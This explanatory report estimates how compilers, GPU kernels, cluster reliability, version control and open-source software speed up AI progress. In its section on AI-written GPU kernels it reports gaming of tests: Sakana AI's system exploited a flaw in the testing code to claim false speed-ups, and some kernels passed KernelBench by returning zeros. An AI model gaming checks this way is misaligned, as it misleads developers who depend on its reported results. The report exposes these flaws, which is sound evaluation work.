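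In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) removed most of the corrections by subtracting a fixed number, instead of the running maximum, from the scores. This leaves the weights unchanged as long as the exponentials stay within range. Their version, written in an extension of Triton, was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 tests. When each token could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, the backward pass was 8.0% faster and the forward pass 1.5% slower. These gains are much smaller than the one from four years earlier, when a single change made attention nearly six times as fast.

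### General compilers and hand-tuned code

Compilers for ordinary programs improve much more slowly. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, proposed a deliberately pessimistic counterpart to Moore's law, in which compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. He reasoned that after some 36 years of research, turning on a compiler's optimisations made a program run about four times as fast.

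*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) measured that ratio on two standard sets of programs. It was 3.3 for programs that work mainly with whole numbers, which implies gains of 2.8% to 3.6% a year, depending on when compiler research began. It was 8.1 for scientific programs, which implies gains of about 4.9% a year. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

This test is rough. Even with optimisations off, the compiler used techniques that the earliest compilers lacked, so the ratio leaves out some of the progress. The ratio could also overstate progress, because Scott used one company's compiler for the fast scientific programs and GNU Fortran for the slow ones, so part of the 8.1 may reflect the choice of compiler. Progress also depends on how good a language's compiler was at the start. A later comparison of two versions of Racket, a less widely used language, found a 15.7-fold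 speed-up over 17 years, though on only one small program.

Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) collects some replies to Proebsting's law. One is that chip designers eventually build some compiler techniques into hardware, so the law understates compiler researchers' contribution. Another is that even an improvement of 3% or 4% a year saves a lot of time and energy across all the world's computers.

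The effect on AI is small, though. If a 4% improvement raised effective compute by the full 4%, a given level of AI would arrive four to six days earlier. That gain would take the entire field of general compilers a year, and most of the field's work affects code that isn't a bottleneck for AI.

Fitting a program to its hardware can produce far larger gains. In "There's Plenty of Room at the Top" (*Science*, 2020), Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT took a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and improved it in stages on a single 18-core computer.

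| Version | Time | Speed-up over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | 1× |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11× |
| C | 9 minutes | 47× |
| Work divided among the cores | 70 seconds | 366× |
| Matrices divided into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,727× |
| Each instruction applied to several numbers | 1.1 seconds | 23,224× |
| Special instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806× |

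Switching to C, a compiled language, gave a 47-fold speedup. The remaining factor of more than 1,300 came largely from programmers reorganising the work to suit the machine. The largest single step, like FlashAttention, kept data in fast memory and reused it.

Programmers usually have a good reason to start with a slow version. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture for MIT students, Leiserson (2018) called performance "the currency of computing", meaning that programmers give it up to get other things, such as code that is clear and easy to maintain. AI researchers can write in Python because somebody else has already written fast matrix multiplication code.

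PyTorch passes matrix multiplications to highly tuned libraries, so nearly all of the 60,000-fold improvement is already part of every training run. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much AI developers could still gain. It counts toward the libraries' total contribution, but their marginal contribution is more like the 7.3% that Stashuk and colleagues obtained.

### When ordinary compiler work reaches AI

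AI compilers share many parts with ordinary ones, most importantly LLVM, an open-source set of compiler components. A front end, such as Clang for C++, translates source code into a common intermediate language. LLVM optimises the result, and a back end turns it into instructions for a particular chip. Compilers for Rust and Swift use LLVM, as do Triton and the compilers for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Triton also uses MLIR, a newer part of the LLVM project that can represent operations on whole blocks of numbers before the compiler breaks those operations down.

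Improvements to LLVM affect AI most directly when they are in its GPU back ends or MLIR. Improvements to its shared optimisation stage can also affect GPU kernels, but matrix multiplication may gain little, because specialists have already arranged its instructions carefully. When LLVM or GCC generates better instructions for ordinary processors, the Python interpreter and the programs that prepare training data run faster, but this matters only if the GPUs have to wait for them. Work on the Rust front end doesn't affect GPU kernels.

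Compiler work can also save developers' time. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language embedded in Python and compiles 20 to 30 times as fast as comparable C++ code. An engineer who tests dozens of versions a day can try more ideas as a result, even though the finished kernel runs no faster.

Triton has a more concentrated effect. It lets programmers describe the operations on one tile of data and leaves most of the details of threads and memory to the compiler. Ansel and colleagues chose it for TorchInductor after noticing that PyTorch users were already writing fast GPU kernels in it, and they say the GPU part of their compiler would not have been possible without it. Improvements to Triton's compiler can now speed up PyTorch programs whose authors have never used Triton.

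Shared tools also make it easier for new chips to compete with Nvidia's. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators, and a small chip company would struggle to support them all. According to the release announcement *PyTorch 2.0*, PyTorch's developers reduced these to about 250 basic operations, which are enough to build a complete version of PyTorch for a new chip. This work may therefore affect AI progress through hardware prices as well as utilisation.

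### More speed from the same chips

MLPerf shows how quickly software can improve after a chip goes on sale. Companies run the same models under the same rules every few months. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, published in April 2026, NVIDIA compared its GB300 system's new results with its first ones, from six months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the "server" tests, requests arrive continuously and need quick answers, while in the "offline" tests the system can process them in any order.

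| Test | Tokens per second per GPU, first results | Six months later | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

The 2.77× in the first row, which NVIDIA advertises as 2.7×, is the best of the four results, and their geometric mean is 1.7×. Compilers and GPU kernels account for only part of the 2.77×. NVIDIA credits faster GPU kernels and more fusion, but also better balancing of requests among the GPUs. The GB300 was new at the time of the first test, so its early software had more room for improvement than older software would have had.

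Gains of this size may not last. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), Nvidia's software improvements between v6.0 and the next round, in September, raised performance by up to 1.6×. In the same round, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips were 95% faster than the GB300. In the best case, six months of software work can thus improve performance as much as a new generation of chips, but the typical gain is considerably smaller. People who divide AI progress among its inputs disagree about whether to count such gains as hardware or software.

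Inference speed also matters for training, because developers now train models partly by having them generate answers and rewarding the good ones. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin ran seven MLPerf training tests 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300. The baseline was an optimised GB300 system, which is a fairer comparison than a GB300 running its original software.

### AI systems that write GPU kernels

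In 2025 Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, Google's main family of models. AlphaEvolve asks a language model to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind applied it to the rules for dividing a matrix multiplication into tiles. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. (Gemini trains on Google's TPUs, so this was the TPU equivalent of a GPU kernel.)

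These two numbers reveal how much of the training time the kernel took up. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%. If *s* is the kernel's share of total training time, then

0.19 × *s* = 0.01, so *s* ≈ 0.05

The kernel took about 5% of training time, though the share could be from about 3% to 8% if Google DeepMind rounded the 1% to the nearest whole number. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a program can save at most the time that part takes, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

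Google DeepMind also said AlphaEvolve had replaced months of engineering with days of automated experiments. The time saved may matter more in the long run than the 1%, because engineers have many other kernels to tune.

Claims about AI-written GPU kernels need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were false, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing code.

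The same problem affects KernelBench, a widely used set of PyTorch tasks for testing AI-written GPU kernels. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) explains one flaw. The benchmark accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the correct one, 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, so a program that returns only zeros passes if all the correct outputs are smaller than that. Two AI-written kernels in the study passed this way. The benchmark's cheating detector missed them because it looks for calls to existing libraries, and they made none. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the test. A developer who used KernelBench scores as a training reward would encourage this behaviour.

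*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrects two sources of false speed-ups. It lets the PyTorch baseline use TF32, a faster number format that runs on tensor cores, so an AI model can't win merely by switching to it. It also tests each GPU kernel on four types of hidden inputs. Across five models, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch after these corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then inspected the code, and the audit confirmed only six as cheats. Most of the remaining speed-ups therefore appear real, although "faster than PyTorch" includes very small gains, and the AI judges may have missed some cheats.

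Improving code that already works has proved harder, at least when researchers simply ask a model to do it. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, researchers asked a model to optimise 11 working GPU kernels over two rounds and got no overall speed-up. The model returned one kernel unchanged, though it ran 67 times slower than the baseline. The researchers also tried 12 tile settings on each of nine kernels and gained 1.2% in total, because the model's first choice was already the best or within 2% of it for seven of the nine.

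AlphaEvolve had a clear advantage over a model working from a single request, since it could measure thousands of versions and build on the fastest. *AVO* goes further by using AI agents that plan, test and debug their own changes to GPU kernels for attention. Such a search depends heavily on its tests, because it will keep a program that exploits a flaw in the tests as readily as one that is faster.

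## Operating systems and cluster software

Operating systems and cluster software supply thousands of chips with data and restart a training run after a failure. They affect how much of the time the chips work, as well as how fast, and even the fastest GPU kernel doesn't help while the run is stopped.

### What an operating system does for a training run

Every server in a training cluster runs its own copy of an operating system, usually Linux. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on servers that each had eight GPUs and two CPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The operating system controls the GPUs through a driver, which is software that usually comes from the chip's maker. It also reserves areas of main memory that GPUs and network cards can read directly.

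Normally, when a program sends data to another machine, the operating-system kernel copies the data into its own memory, splits it into packets and hands them to the network card. This would take too much processor time in the Llama 3 cluster, where the links between GPUs carried 400 gigabits a second, so the cluster used remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, the operating system sets up the connection and checks permissions once, and the network cards then move data between the memories of different machines without the kernel copying it.

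The operating system also isolates jobs from each other, often in containers, which give each program its own files and a limited share of the memory and processor. Isolation matters because GPUs in a training run exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest one. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which competing background tasks and network problems slowed training by an average of 35%. Python's occasional, very short pauses to free unused memory can also slow training, because if each machine pauses at a different moment, all the others have to wait each time. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), engineers at the AI company Reflection switched off these automatic pauses and made all the machines free memory at the same time, every 50 steps.

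### What cluster software adds

A scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines. Reflection built its own on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many servers. Reflection's scheduler assigns work that needs heavy communication between GPUs to GPUs in the same rack, where the links are fastest, and moves less important jobs to make room. Storage software delivers the training data, while monitoring software looks for failed or slow machines. The training program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and everything else it needs to resume.

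The result of all this work, together with that of the compiler and GPU-kernel engineers, is the cluster's useful output:

useful output = share of time running × utilisation

Engineers often use "goodput" or "effective training time" to mean the share of time a training run spends on work that ends up in the final model. If a run crashes 20 minutes after its last checkpoint, those 20 minutes don't count.

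Llama 3's largest model ran for more than 90% of the time at a utilisation of about 41%, so its useful output was at least 37% of the theoretical maximum. Reflection's Beam, from November 2026, ran for 77% of the time at 18%, which gives 14%. But Beam's GPUs have more than twice the peak speed, so each did about 405 trillion useful operations a second while running, compared with 400 trillion for each of Llama 3's. A low percentage can mean that the peak speed of chips has grown faster than anyone's ability to use it.

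### Failures in the Llama 3 run

Meta's 2024 training run is old, but its failure records are unusually detailed. In 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for example to install new firmware.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU memory | 72 | 17% |
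| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other | 78 | 19% |

(Meta gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 is 35% of 419.)

At this rate, someone with a single GPU would see an interruption about once in six years. The run was interrupted so often because it had so many parts, and one failed GPU could force all the others to restart. Software handled nearly all of these restarts, and Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

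### How often to save

A developer who saves too often wastes time saving, and one who saves too rarely loses a lot of work in each crash. Suppose a save stops training for a time *C*, the developer saves at intervals of *T*, and failures come every *M* on average. Saving then takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work, which adds a loss of *T*/(2*M*):

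share of time lost = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

To find the best interval, set the derivative with respect to *T* to zero:

−*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so *T* = √(2*CM*)

This is the Young–Daly rule, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined to include restart time. At the best interval, the two losses are equal and add up to √(2*C*/*M*). *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the rule is a good approximation whatever the statistical pattern of failures, provided they are far enough apart.

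For Llama 3, *M* was about 186 minutes. If each save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be 19 minutes and the run would lose 10% of its time. With 100,000 GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, failures would come every 30 minutes and the loss would rise to 26%.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best interval, one-minute save | Time lost, one-minute save | Time lost, one-second save |
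|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 3.3% |

The last column is closer to current practice. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that most checkpoint saving now happens in the background and that training usually stops for only a few seconds.

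These losses exclude the restart itself. A ten-minute restart would use up another 5% of the time at Llama 3's scale and about 33% with 100,000 GPUs, so at very large scale a quick restart matters even more than a quick save.

The assumption of a constant failure rate per chip is also rough. *TrainMover* quotes an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for one with 16,000. The larger job had 16 times as many GPUs but failed only three times as often. New chips can be less reliable, however. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

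### How developers reduced the loss

One improvement was to keep checkpoints in memory. For the first Gemini models, Google kept spare copies of the model's state in the memory of other machines and recovered from those instead of from storage. *Gemini* (2023) reports that this raised the share of time that training was running from 85% to 97%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such copies while the network is idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, it cut the pause for each save from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds, so ByteDance can save after every training step.

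Restarts became faster too. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready with all their software loaded. When its engineers can't immediately tell which machine is at fault, their system removes a whole group of about eight. Usually only one or two are faulty, but searching for them would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In 19 large jobs, simply restarting on the same machines fixed 23% of failures.

Faults are hardest to find when a chip calculates wrongly without crashing. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, after investigations lasting from several hours to several days.

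Some developers now avoid stopping the whole training run when hardware fails. When a group of chips failed during the training of Gemini 2.5, Google's system continued with the rest at about 97% of normal speed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the old method. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a similar system at Meta. It divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model, so if one group fails, the others can continue. When the failed group returns, it copies the current weights from a healthy group and contributes nothing to the next update. It is then level with the others and doesn't have to repeat the work it missed.

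| Training run | Chips | Share of time running |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, Meta (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | over 90% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, Google (2025) | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |
| Meta (2026) | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Meta (2026) | about 100,000 GPUs | 80%, calculated |
| Beam, Reflection (2026) | 6,144 GPUs | 77%; 92% after fixes |

These figures aren't fully comparable. About a third of Beam's lost time came from using the cluster for other purposes. The percentages also exclude spare machines, and Reflection reserved only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main job. They also exclude the slow return to full speed after a restart. Beam typically resumed training within ten minutes but took another 50 to get back to 95% of its normal speed, so a restart stopped or slowed training for about an hour.

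Meta's 80% is the least certain figure. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stops the whole run for ten minutes, 8 minutes in 18 are productive, or 44%. With their system, the run stops for three minutes and then continues at eleven-twelfths of full speed for seven more, which gives 80%. But in their one full-scale test, the stops added up to more than four and a half minutes. The three-minute figure appears to include two later fixes that Meta had not tested at that scale. Without them, the same calculation gives about 72%.

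On the other hand, the failure rate may be too pessimistic. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate would mean one interruption about every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

Results for even larger clusters come only from simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, assumes that each chip fails once a year, a much higher rate than Llama 3's. With 2.4 million chips, ordinary training would achieve 18% of the cluster's potential output. Continuing without the failed chips would raise this to 40%, and splitting the run into 16 groups that don't wait for each other would raise it to 86%. Splitting the run also changes how the model learns, so it is partly a direct contribution to AI.

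Developers still get large gains from routine work. For the last fifth of Beam's training steps, Reflection adjusted its alerts and checkpoint frequency and improved its detection of faulty hardware. The share of time that training was running rose from 73% to 92%, so the same chips produced 26% more output. But Reflection was mostly catching up with what larger companies had already achieved.

### What one more improvement to the operating system adds

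A slightly faster operating system would make little difference to training. The CPU can queue operations before the GPU needs them, and RDMA lets the heaviest network traffic bypass the kernel. With a faster kernel, the CPU would mostly spend longer waiting for the GPU.

No AI company appears to have published how much of a frontier training run's time the operating-system kernel takes up. The nearest substitute is Google's 2015 study *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, which found that common low-level software used nearly 30% of processor cycles in its data centres. Those machines ran ordinary services, and the figure measures processor time, so it is weak evidence about delays to GPUs in training.

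Inference depends more on the processor, because each token needs many small operations. *TaxBreak* (2026) measured 9,305 GPU-kernel launches per token for one small model. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the same research found a faster processor shortened response times by up to 14%. According to a figure cited in *Blink* (2026), processor scheduling takes up to half of the response time on fast chips, though newer software hides some of this delay by scheduling while the GPU works. Most of these delays come from the framework and the inference software, so Linux developers can do little about them.

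AI agents may give operating-system developers more to improve. *AgentCgroup* (2026) classifies 55–60% of the time agents took to finish their tasks as "OS-level overhead". But that category includes starting containers, running tests and everything else except the language model's own work, and the kernel's share is unknown. This overhead could also matter for training, since Reflection had Beam make more than 100 million practice attempts, many of them in containers.

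Reliability is easier to quantify. Kernel faults caused 5.8% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and interruptions of all kinds took up 3–5% of the time. If kernel faults took as long to fix as other failures, removing all of them would have raised useful output by 0.2–0.3%. With effective compute growing 10 to 30 times a year, the same gain at every frontier developer would let AI reach a given level about 5 to 12 hours sooner. If kernel faults caused the same share of interruptions at 100,000 GPUs, where Meta expects to lose 20% of its output, removing them would let AI reach that level about two days sooner.

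The benefit looks even smaller in ByteDance's records. Kernel crashes made up only 0.4% of incidents across 778,135 jobs, while overloaded processors and exhausted main memory made up 21%. Better limits on what each job can use might prevent some of those incidents, but that is mainly work for cluster engineers. Installing a new kernel can also interrupt training, as maintenance of this kind did at least once a day during the Llama 3 run.

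Even perfect reliability would have a limited effect at present. If every frontier developer matched Gemini 2.5's 93% and then eliminated its remaining lost time, a given level of AI would arrive 7 to 11 days earlier. The potential gain grows with cluster size, especially for network software. At Meta, connecting all the GPUs after a restart took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even after its engineers had modified Nvidia's communication library to speed up the process.

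## Version control, open-source libraries and development methods

Better chips, compilers and cluster software make more computation possible. Version control, issue trackers and development methods mainly save people's time by helping many programmers change the same code without breaking it. Open-source libraries also save time because programmers can reuse existing code. These savings are much harder to measure than the speed of a chip.

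### How Git stores code

Git is the version-control system that most programmers use. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote the first version in 2005. Most older systems stored a list of changes to each file, but Git saves a snapshot of the whole project with each commit, according to its official handbook.

GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) describes the three kinds of object in a snapshot. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the names in one folder and points to a blob for each file and another tree for each subfolder. A commit points to the top folder's tree and to the previous commit, and records the author, date and message. Git names each object by its hash, a 40-character string calculated from the object's contents.

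Identical contents always have the same hash, so Git never needs to store them twice. If a programmer changes one file out of 10,000, Git stores a new blob for that file, new trees for the folders above it and a new commit, and reuses everything else. When it compares two versions, it skips any folder whose hash is the same in both.

An AI team can record a commit's hash with each training run and later recover the exact code used to train a model. The hash doesn't identify the training data or the chips, so the team has to record those separately if it wants to repeat the result.

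A Git branch is a small file that contains the hash of one commit. Creating one takes almost no time or storage, so each researcher can try an idea on a separate branch while colleagues continue working on the main version. To merge two branches, Git finds their last common commit and compares both branches with it. If one researcher changed how the program loads data and another changed how often it saves checkpoints, Git keeps both changes and creates a commit with two parents. If both changed the same line in different ways, Git reports a conflict and a person has to resolve it.

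A merge without conflicts can still break the program. For example, one researcher may rename a function while another adds a line that calls it by the old name.

### Finding the change that broke a program

Suppose a program worked last month and fails today, and programmers have made 1,000 commits in between. Git's documentation describes a command, `git bisect`, that finds the faulty commit by binary search. Git retrieves the commit in the middle and the developer tests it. If it works, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault was already there. Either way, one test rules out half of the commits, so for *n* commits

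number of tests ≈ log₂(*n*)

Each test in a git bisect search halves the number of commits left to check, so 1,000 commits take about ten tests and a million take about 20. bjdean (2026) gives a small example in *git bisect primer*, searching for the commit that misspelled "multiplication" in a short script. Git chose a commit halfway through the history and estimated that 16 would remain after that test, requiring about four more steps.

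Bisection saves more time when tests are slow, as they often are in AI. If each test is a one-hour training run, trying 1,000 commits in order takes about 500 hours on average, while bisection takes about ten. But bisection needs a test with a clear result. A model may train slightly worse by chance, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the history.

### Issue trackers, automated tests and code review

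An issue tracker shows who is working on each bug, so two engineers don't spend a week on the same one. In code review, a second programmer reads each change before it enters the main version. This catches some mistakes and spreads knowledge of the code, but the author often has to wait for the reviewer.

With continuous integration, programmers merge their work into the main version at least once a day, and a server builds and tests the program after every change. The method dates from the late 1990s. Its advocates recommend fixing a broken build before doing anything else and keeping the automatic build to ten minutes or less.

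For an AI team, the value of a test depends largely on how much computing time the fault would have wasted later. A bug that stops a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3 for an hour wastes 16,384 GPU-hours, while a ten-minute test on eight GPUs uses about 1.3. However, some faults appear only on thousands of machines, so small tests can't find them.

### Evidence that these methods save time

According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, one of the industry's great unsolved problems is that programmers' productivity can't be measured directly. Lines of code are a poor measure, since a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting code. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as how productive programmers feel or how many changes they complete.

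The best evidence comes from an experiment on build delays, the time programmers wait for their code to compile. Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green of Google reported it in *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (2023). According to DX's summary in *build times and developer productivity*, Google moved the builds of 15% of its developers to faster machines without telling them. The median developer's builds became only a few seconds faster.

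For two months, the developers with faster builds behaved like everyone else. In the third month, they ran one more build a week on average and submitted 24 more lines of code. They also completed small and medium-sized changes faster, spending 11% less time actively coding and taking 14% less time from start to finish. Google extended the experiment by two months, and the difference persisted. The developers' ratings of their own productivity also rose slightly.

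Because the developers didn't know about the faster machines, enthusiasm for a new tool can't explain the results. But an 11% gain from saving a few seconds is surprisingly large. The researchers tracked many outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would look impressive by chance. The summary also mentions no gain on large changes.

Jaspan and Green also found that developers decide what to do during a build by guessing how long it will take, and often guess wrong. Someone who expects an hour's wait may go to lunch and return long after the build has finished. Showing developers an estimated build time could save them time even if builds were no faster.

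*What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) used surveys instead of an experiment. Every nine months, Google asks each of its engineers to rate how productive they have felt on a scale of one to five. Cheng and colleagues compared changes in each engineer's ratings with changes in 39 other factors, from code quality to the time spent waiting for reviews. This rules out explanations that stay the same between surveys, such as an engineer's education or a habit of choosing the middle answer. It also rules out changes that affect everybody, such as a company-wide bonus, because they can't explain why some engineers' ratings rose while others' fell.

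Code quality, tools and support, and team communication were among the factors associated with productivity. When engineers said their code had improved, they tended to report higher productivity in the next survey, but higher productivity did not predict better code. This is good evidence that the improvement in code came first, but both measures are engineers' opinions, and a move to a better team could improve code quality first and productivity later.

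Cheng and colleagues checked the self-ratings against records of engineers' work, such as how much code they had submitted. A statistical model using these records identified 99% of the engineers who called themselves productive, and 83% of those it identified had called themselves productive. A model that labelled everybody productive could do about as well, since it would identify 100% of them and, if four-fifths of engineers felt productive, would be right 80% of the time.

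Evidence from outside Google is mostly weaker. *Code Red* (2022) examined 39 privately owned codebases and found that tasks took 124% longer in the worst code than in healthy code. The quality scores came from CodeScene, a company that sells such scores. The most complicated parts of a product may also have both messier code and harder tasks. If so, rewriting the code would save much less time than the 124% suggests.

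Studies of continuous integration have a similar problem. An early one followed 246 open-source projects on GitHub that had adopted an automatic testing service, and found that they merged more outside contributions afterwards, with no visible loss of quality. But projects choose when to adopt such a service, and may do so when they are growing anyway. *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022) examined specific practices and found signs of better quality in projects that followed them properly. It also measured productivity by the number of merged contributions, so ten spelling corrections would count as more productivity than one new feature.

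Soares, Sizilio and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development*, reviewed 101 studies. Most reported benefits, and some reported extra technical work. Soares and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured different things and researchers do not agree on what counts as continuous integration.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals about their teams. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) sorts teams into low, medium, high and elite performers, and identifies practices that predict better performance. The same person reports both the practices and the performance, so someone who is happy with their team may exaggerate both. DORA also uses performance to form the groups, so a large gap between elite and low performers doesn't show that any particular practice caused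 it.

None of these studies measured the pace of AI progress, and gains for ordinary programmers may not carry over to AI research. Suppose a researcher spends four hours writing a change and then waits 20 hours for an experiment to run. Cutting coding time by 11% saves 26 minutes out of 24 hours, or 1.8%. The studies also provide little evidence about teams in which AI coding assistants write most of the code.

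### Why $8.8 trillion is the wrong figure for one library

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting all widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion. Their second figure, $8.8 trillion, is what it would cost if every company that uses the software had to write its own version, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That figure is more than twice what the world spent on software in 2020. It is very uncertain, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

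The $8.8 trillion measures a total contribution, because it compares the present with a world that has no open-source software. It also assumes that companies in that world would never share the cost of a replacement. A library that costs $100,000 to write and is used by 10,000 companies therefore adds $1 billion to the estimate, even though those companies could replace it for $10 each by sharing the cost.

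According to the abstract, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), 5% of open-source developers create 96% of this value. The Decoder puts their number at nearly 3,000. An equal split would credit each of them with about $2.8 billion, but the world would clearly not lose that much if one of them retired. The marginal contribution of a new release is usually even smaller, since users already have the previous one.

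Git's total contribution is also large, but Mercurial, which works in much the same way, appeared within weeks of it in 2005. A slightly faster version of Git would now save an AI team a few seconds at a time.

### Would funding public software hasten AGI?

A LessWrong user helping to build a market that rewards useful public work asked whether such funding would speed up AGI, and was prepared to abandon or redesign the market if so. The question was whether AI projects need any shared software that they have failed to produce themselves and that outside money would supply.

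The user first assumed that companies would write too few open-source libraries. Economic theory predicts this because a library can help thousands of companies, but the company that writes it often can't charge them for it. Yet AI companies seemed to be giving away all the software that AI needed. The user recognized that this evidence was weak because outsiders see only the software that companies choose to release.

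One reply pointed out that companies have selfish reasons to publish software and that volunteers can't keep up with them in machine learning. As an example, it contrasted the small library mygrad with PyTorch. Another reply said that a company may give software away to undermine a rival that hopes to profit from something similar. These arguments are persuasive for the most important tools. Meta developed PyTorch and OpenAI developed Triton, and both companies needed the software themselves, so a modest grant to volunteers would probably have changed little.

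A friend of one participant argued that funding open-source machine-learning libraries would mostly shorten the time between a research paper and its use in "a billion real-world projects". Such libraries let any programmer use a known method, but they don't make the strongest models stronger. The friend allowed for one indirect effect on research, since investors who see more working products may put more money into it.

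The participant who had consulted this friend was thinking of smaller software, such as cchardet, which detects how a web page encodes its letters. Many pages give the wrong encoding and come out as garbled text. A better version of cchardet would let AI developers recover a little more training data, or save someone a day's work. A day is trivial for a large company, but AI developers use thousands of such small libraries, and no company has much reason to improve any one of them. Public funding is therefore more likely to make a difference for these libraries than for frameworks such as PyTorch, although each improvement would be tiny.

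The effect also depends on what the money buys. An AI safety researcher in the thread said that companies produce too few public tools for checking dataset quality, and that safety organisations spend a lot of time building their own software for large experiments. Funding these tools could help safety research more than it helps the frontier companies, which can afford to build their own.

### arXiv as shared infrastructure

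AI researchers also depend on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them. Yonatan Cale, a software engineer, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether it would be valuable to lead a rewrite of the site's software, which dates from 1991. Cale expected to make a difference because arXiv was struggling to hire.

Commenters suggested features such as code inside papers, easier citation downloads and forecasts of whether a result would replicate. Several were more interested in having arXiv screen out dangerous biology papers. Cale later learned that arXiv and similar sites already did some screening and concluded that the work would probably go ahead without them.

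By 2026, arXiv's main problem was its moderators' limited time, though four years earlier it might have seemed to be slow software. On 1 October, Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that each person could submit only two papers a month. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers led to almost 9,000 support requests, about one for every four or five papers. Boboris blamed AI tools for part of the increase and called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

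Avasthi (2026) objected that, under the policy, moderators' capacity determines how much science enters the record each month. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, which penalises researchers who take risks. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting.

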